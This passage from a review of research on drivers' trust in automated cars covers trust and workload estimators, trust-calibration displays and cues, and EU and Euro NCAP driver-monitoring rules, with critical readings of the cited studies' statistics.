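A better test is whether the model can predict behaviour it was not fitted to. Jeevanandam and Jain tried this with seven people, fitting the model to the first half of the drive and predicting the second. All three states stayed within the 0.1 limit for only one person. Predictions of reliance were more than 80% accurate for four people but only 36% and 41% accurate for two others, which is worse than tossing a coin. For one person, the model predicted all three times she took control in the second half. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the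 seven were people for whom it had already fitted the whole drive well, including the second half.

### A range instead of a single value

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) turns this model into an estimator that runs during the drive. The estimator assumes only that errors never exceed a certain size, and it tracks every combination of trust, risk and workload that is still possible. A Kalman filter assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but a few minutes of driving provide too little data to check that for one person.

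In an example that tracks only trust, the estimator starts a step with a range of 0.60 to 0.70. With the values from the roadworks example, the equation for an ordinary road moves this to 0.602 to 0.700. If the largest possible error is 0.01, the range widens to 0.592 to 0.710. Suppose the driver still has the automation on, and her earlier behaviour suggests that she uses it only when her trust is at least 0.65. The estimator can then discard everything lower, which leaves 0.65 to 0.71. If a step leaves no possible values, the model must be wrong about her, and the estimator refits it at her next rating.

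The estimator also replaces the fixed rule for reliance with a small decision tree for each person. For example, one participant tended to use the automation when her perceived risk was below 0.3 and her trust was above 0.65. Each update took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer, and refitting took about 6 to 10 seconds, so the estimator should be fast enough to use in a car.

Twenty people completed the same kind of simulated drive. The researchers excluded two who crashed and three who never switched the automation on or off during the part of the drive used for fitting. They then measured consistency, the share of later ratings compatible with the estimated range. Consistency was at least 75% for 11 people and 100% for four of those.

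Consistency percentages such as 67%, 75% and 80% suggest that most people gave only three to five ratings in the test period, so 75% may mean three out of four. Ratings are also more likely to be consistent with the estimated range when that range is wide. For one person with 100% consistency, the range covered on average only 0.4% of the possible values, which is impressive. For another, it covered 38%, so it gave the car little information about her trust.

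Jeevanandam and Jain also used the estimates to predict whether the automation would be on 15 to 60 seconds later. They compared these predictions with those of a particle filter, which follows 1,000 guesses about the driver's state and gives more weight to those that fit her behaviour, and with those of the model without any new observations. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a moment when the automation was on above one when it was off. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

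| Seconds ahead | No new observations: mean (median) | Particle filter: mean (median) | Set-based estimator: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.75) |
| 30 | 0.67 (0.74) | 0.71 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.76) |
| 45 | 0.68 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.90) |
| 60 | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.80) | 0.82 (0.87) |

The set-based estimator had the highest mean every time, but its lead over the particle filter was only 0.02 to 0.06. Scores varied far more between people, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.25 for these two methods, and the paper reports no significance test. At 15 seconds, the particle filter had a slightly higher median.

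The comparison may also have put the particle filter at a disadvantage. The filter modeled errors with a bell curve whose standard deviation was the largest error the set-based estimator allowed. About a third of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation from the middle, so the particle filter often allowed for errors that the set-based estimator ruled out.

Surprisingly, predictions were better when made further ahead. The median score of the method without new observations also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82, even though its predictions do not depend on how far ahead the other methods predict. The rows therefore probably cover different parts of the drive, and the later parts may have been easier to predict.

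### Attentive drivers and automation that never failed

Both papers describe the simulated car as Level 3, but participants were told to pay attention and be ready to take control at any time to avoid an accident, and they had no book, phone or game. In practice they were supervising the car, as drivers do in partial automation (Level 2). Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that the lack of another task explains why workload affected reliance for only one person in the earlier experiment. A driver reading on a motorway might have different thresholds and might not notice the roadworks that are supposed to change her trust.

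The automation could also complete the whole route without a mistake, though nobody told the participants this. Trust fell on average in roadworks, even though the car could handle them. A driver in this experiment could therefore trust the car too little but not too much. The data can show whether the model follows a person's ratings, but not whether that person's trust was warranted or whether an estimator could identify an overtrusting driver before the automation failed.

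Another difficulty is that some drivers rarely switch the automation on or off. The researchers excluded three people because they never did, and many motorway drivers would probably leave the automation on until their exit. Such a driver's reliance would look the same whether she trusted the car completely or was about to take over. The estimator would then depend almost entirely on her ratings, and she would have to interrupt her reading to give them. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to test eye tracking and heart rate as substitutes.

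### Recognising trust from the body

Ayoub and colleagues tried to build an estimator that needs no trust ratings after training. They used boosted decision trees to classify each moment as trust (a rating of 5 or more out of 10) or distrust, based on heart rate, skin conductance and gaze from the previous 25 seconds. Their main result was an F1 score of 89.1%, which combines the share of "trust" classifications that were correct with the share of actual trust moments that were identified.

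However, 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were in the trust category. A program that always answered "trust" would have an F1 score of about 88% and an accuracy of 78%, while the trees' accuracy was 82%. Judging from the published figures, the trees identified only about 150 of the 484 moments of distrust. When Ayoub and colleagues trained and tested them on equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals appear to contain some information about trust, but much less than the main result suggests.

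As with the awareness estimators, the trees may have learned to recognise individuals, because the paper does not describe keeping each person's ratings together when separating training data from test data. Heart rate was the most influential measure. Each driver had either a car that gave only correct alarms or one that missed hazards, so the trees could have used her usual heart rate to infer which car she had.

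Bhalla and colleagues report a much higher figure, 94% accuracy, in a study of 31 people in a fully automated simulated car. They used a random forest to predict trust on a ten-point scale from gaze direction, facial expressions and heart rate. Logistic regression, a simpler method, was only 26% accurate.

The data preparation may explain most of this gap. Each person gave only 17 ratings, and the researchers filled in the values between them with straight lines. They then cut the recordings into ten-second windows, each starting a tenth of a second after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared about 99% of their data and usually had the same label. If they divided the windows at random, nearly every test window would have an almost identical window in the forest's training data.

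Results for comfort add to this suspicion. Participants reported discomfort continuously with a handheld lever, so the researchers did not have to fill in values. A random forest using the same signals explained only 16% of the variation in comfort, even though people who reported more discomfort also reported much less trust. Bhalla and colleagues have published their recordings, so other researchers can repeat the test while keeping each person's data together.

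### Do drivers fall into types?

If a car has only a few minutes of data on a new driver, it might start with values from similar people. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, looked for such groups among 70 students who went through eight takeover events in a simulator. Depending on the group, the car gave only correct takeover requests, gave some false alarms or missed some hazards. The researchers combined 48 measures, including personality, trust before and during the drive, and emotions, and had a clustering program sort people by how similar they were. It produced three groups, with trust shown here on a scale from 0 to 1:

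| Profile | People | Initial trust in the car | Average trust during the drive | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident copilots | 31 | 0.55 | 0.69 | Trust rises despite errors |
| Myopic pragmatists | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 | Trust follows the latest success or failure |
| Reluctant automators | 16 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Trust stays low or falls |

The myopic pragmatists started with the most trust but did not remain the most trusting group, so a prediction based only on initial trust would have been wrong about which group trusted the car most later on. This difference in how the groups' trust changed could also matter for the Kalman filter, which assumes that a missed hazard has the same average effect on every driver.

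A second program predicted people's profiles with an F1 score of 0.90, but it used the same 48 measures used to create the profiles. The score therefore shows that the program could reproduce the profiles, but it doesn't show that a car could recognise them. Some of the most useful measures were emotions, such as feeling "freaked out" or confused, which participants rated after the drive.

The most influential measure was whether the car had made correct requests, raised false alarms or missed hazards, which alone predicted the driver's profile correctly 60% of the time. A profile may therefore partly describe what happened to a driver, and someone who looks like a reluctant automator after several missed hazards might have been a confident copilot in a more reliable car. To choose starting values for a new driver, a car would need to predict her profile from questions she could answer before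 setting off, but Avetisyan and colleagues do not report how accurately those answers alone predict it.

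## Bringing trust into line with what the car can do

A car that estimates its driver's trust can also try to correct that trust. It might show her how confident it is, explain what it is about to do, or warn her that it is near its limits. Each of these can change her trust without making it more accurate. If a display raises her trust just before roadworks the car cannot handle, she is worse off even if she likes the display.

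### What counts as success

Trust calibration succeeds when trust, or the reliance that follows from it, rises where the automation does well and falls where it does badly. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that could show whether this happens. They required each study to measure trust, define how capable the system was and compare the two. They left out studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust might have been unwarranted. They selected 96 papers, none of which reported a field study.

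This table uses invented trust ratings, from 0 to 100, to show why the comparison matters.

| Display | Trust where the car drives well | Trust where it drives badly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Display A | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Display B | 70 | 40 | 30 |

Display A raises trust by 15 points everywhere, so it persuades drivers without informing them. Display B makes trust follow the car's ability. The improvement is:

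improvement = difference with the display − difference without it

This is 0 for display A and 25 for display B. It measures what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. An experiment in which the car never makes a mistake can produce only the first column of ratings, where display A looks better.

Drivers' trust could rise and fall with the car's ability and still be too high in every situation, so researchers also need to check whether drivers rely on the car at the right times. Asking drivers whether their trust is accurate is not enough. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing this directly requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

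### What drivers learn before and during the first drive

Information before the first drive sets expectations, which the driver then compares with what the car does. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) cites Kraus and colleagues (2019) on how prior information and early experience shift trust. Kraus and colleagues ran two simulator experiments in which the car drove itself on a motorway while participants played a game on a tablet. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 several times along the way.

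In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 in the group whose car never malfunctioned. In the other group, the car malfunctioned once and stopped at the side of the road. Trust then fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but it recovered by the next rating and later reached 5.99, not significantly different from the first group's 5.72. Across both groups, the first takeover request lowered trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but it was back at 5.52 by the next rating.

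The second experiment added preparation for about half of its 47 participants. They learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction and the resulting emergency stop during practice. When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without this preparation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had it.

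The preparation made trust steadier, but it is harder to say whether it made trust more accurate. One way to judge is to calculate how much a malfunction should matter. Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, treat trust as a belief that changes with each success and failure. In the simplest model of this kind, a person who starts with no expectations and sees s successes and f failures should expect the next event to go well with probability:

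(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

After seven successful overtaking manoeuvres, this value is 0.89. After six successes and one malfunction, as in Kraus and colleagues' first experiment, it is 0.78. Someone who learned only from these outcomes would trust the second car less, yet participants trusted the two cars about equally. That may be reasonable if they counted the safe stop as a success. Wen and Mounir's full model also includes forgetting, which would let trust recover, but they tested it only on simulated drivers.

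The same reasoning applies to prior information. A driver who expects an occasional malfunction has little reason to lose trust when one happens, but she should start with less trust than a driver who expects none. Kraus and colleagues found little sign of this lower starting trust. Before the drive, average trust was 5.19 among prepared participants and 5.33 among the others. Each of the four groups had only 11 to 13 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

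*From Overtrust to Distrust* treats a rise in trust as calibration. Its 26 drivers went through four takeovers in a simulator. By the third, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among drivers who started with low trust, and by 0.69 among the rest. But the experiment did not vary the automation's reliability, so it cannot show that the later ratings were more accurate. Part of the larger rise may also be a statistical effect, because people who give an unusually low first rating by chance tend to give a more typical one next time.

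The drivers did not become significantly slower to take over as their trust rose. However, the data are compatible with the fourth takeover being up to 0.47 seconds slower than the first on average. A car at 120 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* has a better design for testing calibration. It compared automation that performed correctly 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, and had drivers start with either too much or too little trust. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reports that drivers adjusted their trust quickly when the car clearly showed its limitations. It also cites work by Payre and colleagues in which trained drivers reacted faster and had better-calibrated trust than untrained ones.

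Driving experience does not always correct a poor introduction to the system. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* studied 90 drivers who had never used partial automation (Level 2). Many of the differences in their understanding and confidence before the drive persisted afterwards, and some grew. An uneventful drive gives an overconfident driver no evidence that she is wrong, so a brief, safe demonstration of a limitation may teach her more than another hour in which the system works faultlessly.

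### Showing the driver how confident the car is

Prior information describes what the car can do in general. A confidence display shows how well the car is likely to handle current conditions, so the driver can trust the car on a clear motorway and prepare to take over when the lane markings fade.

The benefit depends on how closely the displayed confidence matches the car's real performance. Suppose the automation fails in 10% of difficult situations. An accurate display shows low confidence before 90% of the failures and before 10% of the successes. An inconsistent one shows it before 60% of the failures and 40% of the successes. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure after each message:

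| Display | After "low confidence" | After "high confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Accurate | 50% | 1% |
| Inconsistent | 14% | 7% |

The driver learns little from either message on the inconsistent display. If she treats the display as accurate, she will often prepare for a takeover needlessly, and she will relax when the chance of failure is still 7%.

Lee and Pitts, in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, tested inconsistent confidence information with 20 people in a driving simulator. When the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability, participants made more correct decisions about taking over and trusted the system more. The correct decisions are the stronger evidence because they show that people relied on the car at better times. Higher trust alone would be weak evidence, but the increase may be warranted here because a car with an accurate display is easier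 to use safely. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

An earlier simulator experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) gave 34 volunteers notices that the automation was performing below its best but could continue. Sometimes the car then drifted out of its lane. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices perfectly matched the need to take over. Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began if the match was poor and they could not see the cause of the problem.

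Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to unreliable warnings. Drivers still judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition tested. A manufacturer that relied on customer ratings could therefore miss that drivers were learning to ignore its display.

Showing drivers how confident the car is can slow them down. In *Can you rely on me*, 49 people in a simulator helped an automated car decide whether to stop for a pedestrian whose behaviour it could not predict with certainty. They took longer to enter their decision when the car displayed a confidence value along with its intended action. They took longest when the value was low, which is when the car most needed their help. With the value displayed, they also trusted the car less and found it less usable. Lower trust may have been appropriate for an uncertain car, but the delay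 would matter on the road.

*From Overtrust to Distrust*, however, cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw how uncertain the automation was trusted it less and took over faster. The timing of the information may explain the difference. A driver who sees the automation's confidence falling well before a takeover can put her book down early, whereas a percentage that appears when she already has to decide gives her one more thing to interpret.

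Any such display requires the car to estimate its own ability. Rodrigues de Campos, Knauss and colleagues, in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, investigate a system that estimates what the automation can do in a given context. Fog or poor lane markings may be easy to include in such an estimate. Silent failures are harder to include, because missing an obstacle puts the car in danger and may also leave its estimate of its own ability too high.

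### Explanations that may be wrong

Unlike a confidence value, an explanation can help the driver understand why the car is having trouble, but it takes time to hear and may sound convincing even when it is false.

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested explanations with 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car. A small robot beside the driver announced events and asked the driver to take over. All of its information was accurate for 15 people, while one in three pieces was false for the other 15. On the first drive, the robot immediately gave the reason for each announcement. On the second, it gave only the basic message, and drivers could ask for more.

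Drivers with the inaccurate robot took longer to take over, averaging 2.45 seconds instead of 1.54. At 120 km/h, a car travels 30 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers spent that time checking the road for confirmation. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

Drivers given the full explanation agreed to take over about equally often whether or not their robot was accurate, but those given the shorter message agreed less often if it was inaccurate. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations made people trust an unreliable robot too much.

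This conclusion assumes that compliance is a sign of trust, and that this trust ought to fall. But a Level 3 driver has to respond to a takeover request even if one detail in the explanation is wrong. By that standard, the drivers who refused after the shorter message were wrong to do so. Refusing was also unusually safe in the experiment, because participants knew they could ignore a request, and the car avoided the obstacle by itself when they did.

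Two other features weaken the comparison. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests, so a few people could have produced the difference. Everyone heard the full explanations first, so by the second drive people in the inaccurate group had already heard many false statements. That could have made them less willing to comply, whatever the length of the message.

Earlier research on explanations also conflicts. Taylor and colleagues cite a target-recognition experiment by Entin and Entin in which more information from an automated assistant led to the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not. This would happen if explanations persuaded people regardless of accuracy. But Taylor and colleagues also cite Seong and Bisantz, who found that more information reduced the harm done by an unreliable system. The results may differ because of whether people could check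 the information. A driver can look for a lorry that the car mentions, but she cannot easily check a statement about the car's sensors.

Drivers' preferences are a poor guide to the right amount of explanation. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the 30 participants preferred to hear the reasons straight away, although some found them distracting. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang found in a simulator study of 39 people that drivers preferred more information, but that it might slow their responses to hazards.

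### Displays that adapt to the road scene

The car could show more information only when the driving scene is risky. In *VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving*, Ren, Zheng and Colley (2026) used a vision-language model to assess the risk in a scene and adjust a head-up display to match. In one version, the model chose the display settings directly, while in another it labelled the risks first. An online study of 22 people compared these versions with two fixed displays.

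The version that labelled the risks first led to higher trust, higher perceived safety and lower mental load than the version that chose the settings directly. Ren and colleagues suggest that separating risk labelling from the choice of settings makes changes in the display easier to interpret. The lower mental load is useful in itself, but higher trust and perceived safety are not evidence of calibration, because people may feel safer even when they are no safer.

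The risk in a scene also differs from the car's ability to handle it. A crowded junction may be risky but well within the car's ability, while a quiet road with misleading temporary markings may look safe but be hard for the automation to handle. A display that responds only to visible risk could therefore lower trust at the junction and raise it on the quiet road. To test whether such a display calibrates trust, researchers would need to include both kinds of scene, and scenes where the model misjudges the risk, and measure whether drivers rely on the car at the right times.

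### Cues that respond to the driver's choices

None of these displays depends on whether the driver trusts the car too much, and a driver who does may be the least likely to look at a confidence display. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, also point out that people need new evidence to change their trust but may not get it unless they change their behaviour first. For example, a driver who keeps reading will not see that the car has trouble with faded markings.

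Okamura and Yamada therefore tested a system that monitors people's choices and gives them a cue only when they seem to be relying on the automation at the wrong time. It compares P(auto), the chance that the automation will succeed, with P(human), the chance that the person would:

- over-reliance: the person uses the automation although P(human) > P(auto)
- under-reliance: the person does the task herself although P(human) < P(auto)

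The system is built on the assumption that people who use the automation expect it to do better than they would, so it doesn't need to measure trust directly.

The participants inspected roads for potholes from a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable in a storm, while people were assumed to do better than 75% in either. The system then followed these steps:

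1. Record whether the participant used the automatic inspection or did it herself.
2. Compare P(human) with P(auto) in the current weather.
3. If she used the automatic inspection although she would probably have done better, record an error.
4. If she had made the same error at either of the two previous checkpoints, show a cue.
5. Repeat at the next checkpoint.

The two-error rule prevents the system from reacting to a single odd choice. Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included. Different groups received different cues, and one group received none. The table shows how often people did the inspection themselves.

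| Cue | Good weather | Storm | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 7 |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 26 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 22 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 46 |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 17 |

All participants could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability, hear the thunder and notice the poor visibility. Without a cue, this information did not significantly change people's choices. The most effective cue was the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." During the storm, people who received it were also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them than people who received no cue. Their overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

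With the cues, reliance followed ability more closely, which is better evidence of calibration than most of the driving studies provide. People who saw the written message also seemed to need it less over time. It appeared for 45% of them at the tenth checkpoint and 7% at the fifteenth, though the decline was uneven.

However, the weather never improved again, so it is unclear from the experiment whether people would have gone back to the automatic inspection once it became reliable or had simply learned to avoid it. Okamura and Yamada also tested only over-reliance, so cues to encourage people who trusted the drone too little remain untested.

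Moving the method into a car makes P(human) harder to estimate, because it depends on what the driver is aware of. Suppose the car has a 60% chance of getting through the roadworks without help. An attentive driver might have a 99% chance, so she should take over. A driver who has just looked up from her book might have only a 40% chance, so the automation should keep control for the moment. The car should cue her to look at the road, and should slow down to give her time. The awareness estimate therefore helps determine whether a driver is relying on the car too much.

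Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P(human) by a factor below 1 for people who would rather do something else. This could be risky in a car. If the attentive driver wants to keep reading and the factor is 0.6, her 99% becomes 59%, just below the car's 60%, and she doesn't get the cue she needs.

Waiting for a second error may also be too slow, because a driver may meet only one set of roadworks on a journey. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an alternative called Pred-RC, which decides whether to show a cue by comparing how likely the person is to rely on the machine with and without it. A car could use this method before the driver makes a mistake, if it had enough data on how she responds to cues.

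### Choosing whether to encourage, warn or stay silent

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, whose Kalman filter tracks trust from the driver's behaviour, also proposed a way to act on such estimates. *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that changes how it communicates with the driver, warning her when she trusts it too much and encouraging her when she trusts it too little.

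The uncertainty in the estimate should affect that choice. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the new trust estimate was 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the car's ability on the next stretch warrants trust of 50, there is an 81% chance that the driver trusts it too much. If it warrants trust of 60, there is only a 59% chance that she trusts it too little.

Encouragement needs stronger evidence than a warning, because encouraging a driver who already trusts the car too much could be dangerous. The rule for deciding when to warn can be adapted to decide when to encourage. If wrongly encouraging a driver does nine times as much harm as rightly encouraging her does good, the car should encourage her only when the estimated probability that she trusts it too little is at least 90%, so it should stay silent at 59%.

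These calculations assume that trust and ability share a scale, but a trust rating of 60 does not necessarily mean that the driver expects the car to succeed 60% of the time. Developers would have to measure how much drivers rely on the car at each trust rating, perhaps separately for each driver. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan and Ayoub, 2023) proposes using trust profiles to personalise calibration. The same warning might barely affect a driver whose trust rises despite errors, while a driver whose trust drops after a failure might respond by switching the automation off.

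Every message also takes some of the driver's attention. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) presents a planner that balances the benefit of showing more information against the extra workload. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for making a series of decisions when important quantities, here trust and workload, are hidden. A patent, *System and method for providing adaptive trust calibration in driving automation*, describes using the driver's gaze and her reliance on the automation to decide how much information to show.

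A simplified example with invented figures shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a detailed display corrects overtrust 60% of the time, which is worth 10 points, but costs 8 points if the driver is already overloaded. Its expected value is:

10 × 0.6 × P(overtrust) − 8 × P(overloaded)

If the chance of overtrust is 70% and the chance of overload is 20%, the display is worth 2.6 points and the car should show it. If the chance of overload rises to 60%, the value falls to −0.6 and a simpler display is better. A full planner also accounts for later decisions. For example, it might show the details on a quiet stretch before the roadworks, because the driver will be busier when she reaches them.

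Calibrating trust has a different purpose at Level 2, the level of automation that Akash and colleagues considered. The driver must keep watching the road no matter how accurate her trust is, so the planner can help her decide when to intervene but must not encourage her to look away.

The car can also reduce the mismatch between trust and capability by changing what it does rather than what the driver believes. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a route planner that accounts for the driver's trust and how likely she is to take over, with the aim of improving the user's experience. A similar planner could improve safety by avoiding roads where the automation is weak and the driver is likely to trust it too much. But if it only chose roads that kept her trust high, she might be less prepared when the car could no longer avoid a difficult one.

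### When more awareness brings more trust

A display meant to improve drivers' awareness can also raise their trust. Petersen and colleagues found that drivers with more situation awareness trusted the automation more and did better at a non-driving task. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites this result and similarly reports that drivers who trusted the car more completed more of a search task on a tablet (a correlation of 0.43).

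An increase in trust can be calibration. A driver who looks up and sees the car leave a safe gap for a merging lorry has good evidence that it can handle traffic. If she had distrusted it because she didn't know what it had detected, her trust should rise, and she can reasonably return to her book.

A display is merely persuasive if it would raise a driver's trust just as much when the car was about to fail. Smooth graphics and a confident voice may suggest competence without providing evidence of it. The green line in Wang, He and colleagues' head-up display is an example, because it raised trust even just after the automation had failed.

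To test whether an awareness display helps calibrate trust, researchers would need to give some drivers a capable car and others a car that makes mistakes, with the same display in both. If the display helps, it should raise trust in the capable car and lower it in the error-prone one. Drivers of the error-prone car should also look up more or take over sooner. Better performance at a non-driving task would not be enough evidence, because both well-informed and overconfident drivers may concentrate harder on it.

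*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that when an automated car shared its awareness of complex city traffic, drivers switched the automation off less often and did not take longer to respond to takeover requests. This is a good result if the interventions prevented by sharing this information were needless, but a sign of overtrust if some of them would have avoided a collision. Counting needed and needless interventions separately would show which is the case.

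### Relying on the monitor as a safety net

A system that detects inattention and overtrust may itself cause overtrust. The driver may pay less attention because she expects the car to detect when she has missed something and alert her in time. She would then trust both the automation and the monitor, and either could fail.

Some evidence supports this concern. Drivers in the Delft experiment looked away more when the car steered for them, and Pandey's participants looked up less with the vibrating armband. Both groups had good reason to rely on the support, though, because it never failed.

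People can also come to depend on a car quickly. *Do you trust me* found that after a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers did not intervene when an apparently automated car swerved or braked to avoid a sudden hazard. It interprets this as trust, but did not measure trust with a questionnaire. The drivers may also have had too little time to act, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would treat a monitor.

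Other results are more reassuring. The Volvo employees did not trigger more warnings about long glances while the system was active, which suggests that they did not treat the warnings as permission to look away. But their average glance away grew longer over the study. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, people who received the written message increasingly chose the manual inspection without waiting for a cue.

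None of these studies directly tested whether drivers relied on a monitor, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Let p be the share of time that the driver is unaware of something important, m the share of those lapses that the monitor misses while working, and u the share of time that it isn't working. The share of time in which she is unaware and unprotected is:

p × [u + (1 − u) × m]

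Suppose a driver without a monitor is unaware 10% of the time. With a monitor that is out of action 10% of the time and misses 23% of lapses when working, she would be both unaware and unprotected only 3.1% of the time. The 23% is the rate at which Biswas and colleagues' network missed unnoticed road users. If the monitor made her careless and she was unaware 20% of the time, the figure would rise to 6.1%, still below the original 10%. She would have to be unaware about a third of the time before the monitor left her worse off.

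This assumes that every alert works and that the driver's lapses stay as easy to detect as before, but these assumptions may be wrong. If she learns that facing forward prevents alerts, she may look at the road while still thinking about her book. If the monitor then misses 80% of her lapses and she is unaware 20% of the time, she is unprotected 16.4% of the time, compared with 10% without the monitor. A change in the kind of inattention could therefore be more dangerous than a moderate increase in the amount.

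Researchers could test this by giving drivers monitors of different reliability in a simulator and later turning the monitor off without telling them. Drivers with well-calibrated trust would check the road more often when their monitor was less reliable. If drivers checked equally rarely whichever monitor they had, and still did so after the alerts stopped, they would be relying on the monitor regardless of how well it worked.

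## Driver monitoring in cars on sale: rules, limits and misuse

How far a driver can safely rely on a monitor depends on what it measures. The monitors in cars on sale typically check whether the driver's eyes are open, roughly where she is looking and whether her hands are on the wheel. Europe's main rules and safety tests do not require a car to estimate what she has noticed.

### What the car measures

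A small camera on the steering column, dashboard or mirror films the driver's face. It usually uses infrared light, so it can film at night without dazzling the driver. Software finds the eyes and eyelids and calculates which way the head is turned. Long eye closures indicate sleep. The test rules of Euro NCAP, a European body that gives new cars safety ratings, define a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of at least three seconds as sleep (*Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol*, 2026).

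Engineers call it an "owl" movement when a driver looks away by turning her head, and a "lizard" movement when she moves mainly her eyes. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone in her lap.

Many cars also check whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. Some measure the slight turning force that hands apply to the wheel, but this method can miss a light grip or register a hanging weight as a hand. Others have a wheel that senses touch. Neither method detects where the driver is looking.

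The software decides whether the driver is distracted mainly by sorting her gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the mirrors and her lap. The research estimators described earlier instead match gaze to individual road users. At the roadworks, a zone-based monitor would class the driver as attentive once she faced the windscreen, even if she had never looked at the van.

Takeover readiness has no agreed technical test. *Road vehicles* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), offers a framework and common terms for driver readiness at Level 2 but sets no technical requirements for monitoring.

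### Sunglasses, sunlight and differences between faces

A camera can fail to detect the driver's eyes behind dark lenses, under a hat or in harsh light. Euro NCAP lists the conditions in which monitoring must work, and others in which it may fail as long as the car informs the driver within ten seconds.

| What varies | Monitoring must work | Monitoring may fail if the car informs the driver |
|---|---|---|
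| Light | From 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | |
| Glasses | Lenses that let through more than 70% of the camera's light | Lenses that let through less than 15% |
| Face covering | Face masks, short and long beards | Hats, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up |
| Eyes and skin | Eyelid openings of 6 to 12 mm, all six types on a standard skin scale | |
| Hands | | One hand at the top of the steering wheel |

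The percentages refer to the light the camera uses, so sunglasses that look black to a person may be almost clear to an infrared camera. The list does not cover lenses that let through between 15% and 70% of that light.

Manufacturers provide most of the evidence, and test laboratories check a sample. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears an accessory chosen at random from a set list. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the driver also blocks its view with a hand for at least ten seconds. But the laboratory must avoid strong shadows and driving towards or away from direct sun, so the track tests leave out some of the most difficult lighting conditions.

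### The EU warning for drivers who look down

The EU's distraction-warning requirement first applied on 7 July 2024 under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). Since 7 July 2026 it has covered every new car sold in the EU, according to Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*. The warning is based on the driver's gaze and mainly concerns manual driving. A car may switch it off while a Level 2 or Level 3 system with its own suitable monitoring is active.

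The technical details are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The warning zone begins 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and takes in her lap, the gear lever and usually the central screen. By default it excludes the windows and a ten-degree margin around them. The car must warn her after she has looked into this zone for:

- 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more
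- 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more

At 120 km/h, a car travels 117 metres in 3.5 seconds. The limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared, which adds 50 metres. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and may grow stronger until the driver looks up. The driver can turn it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

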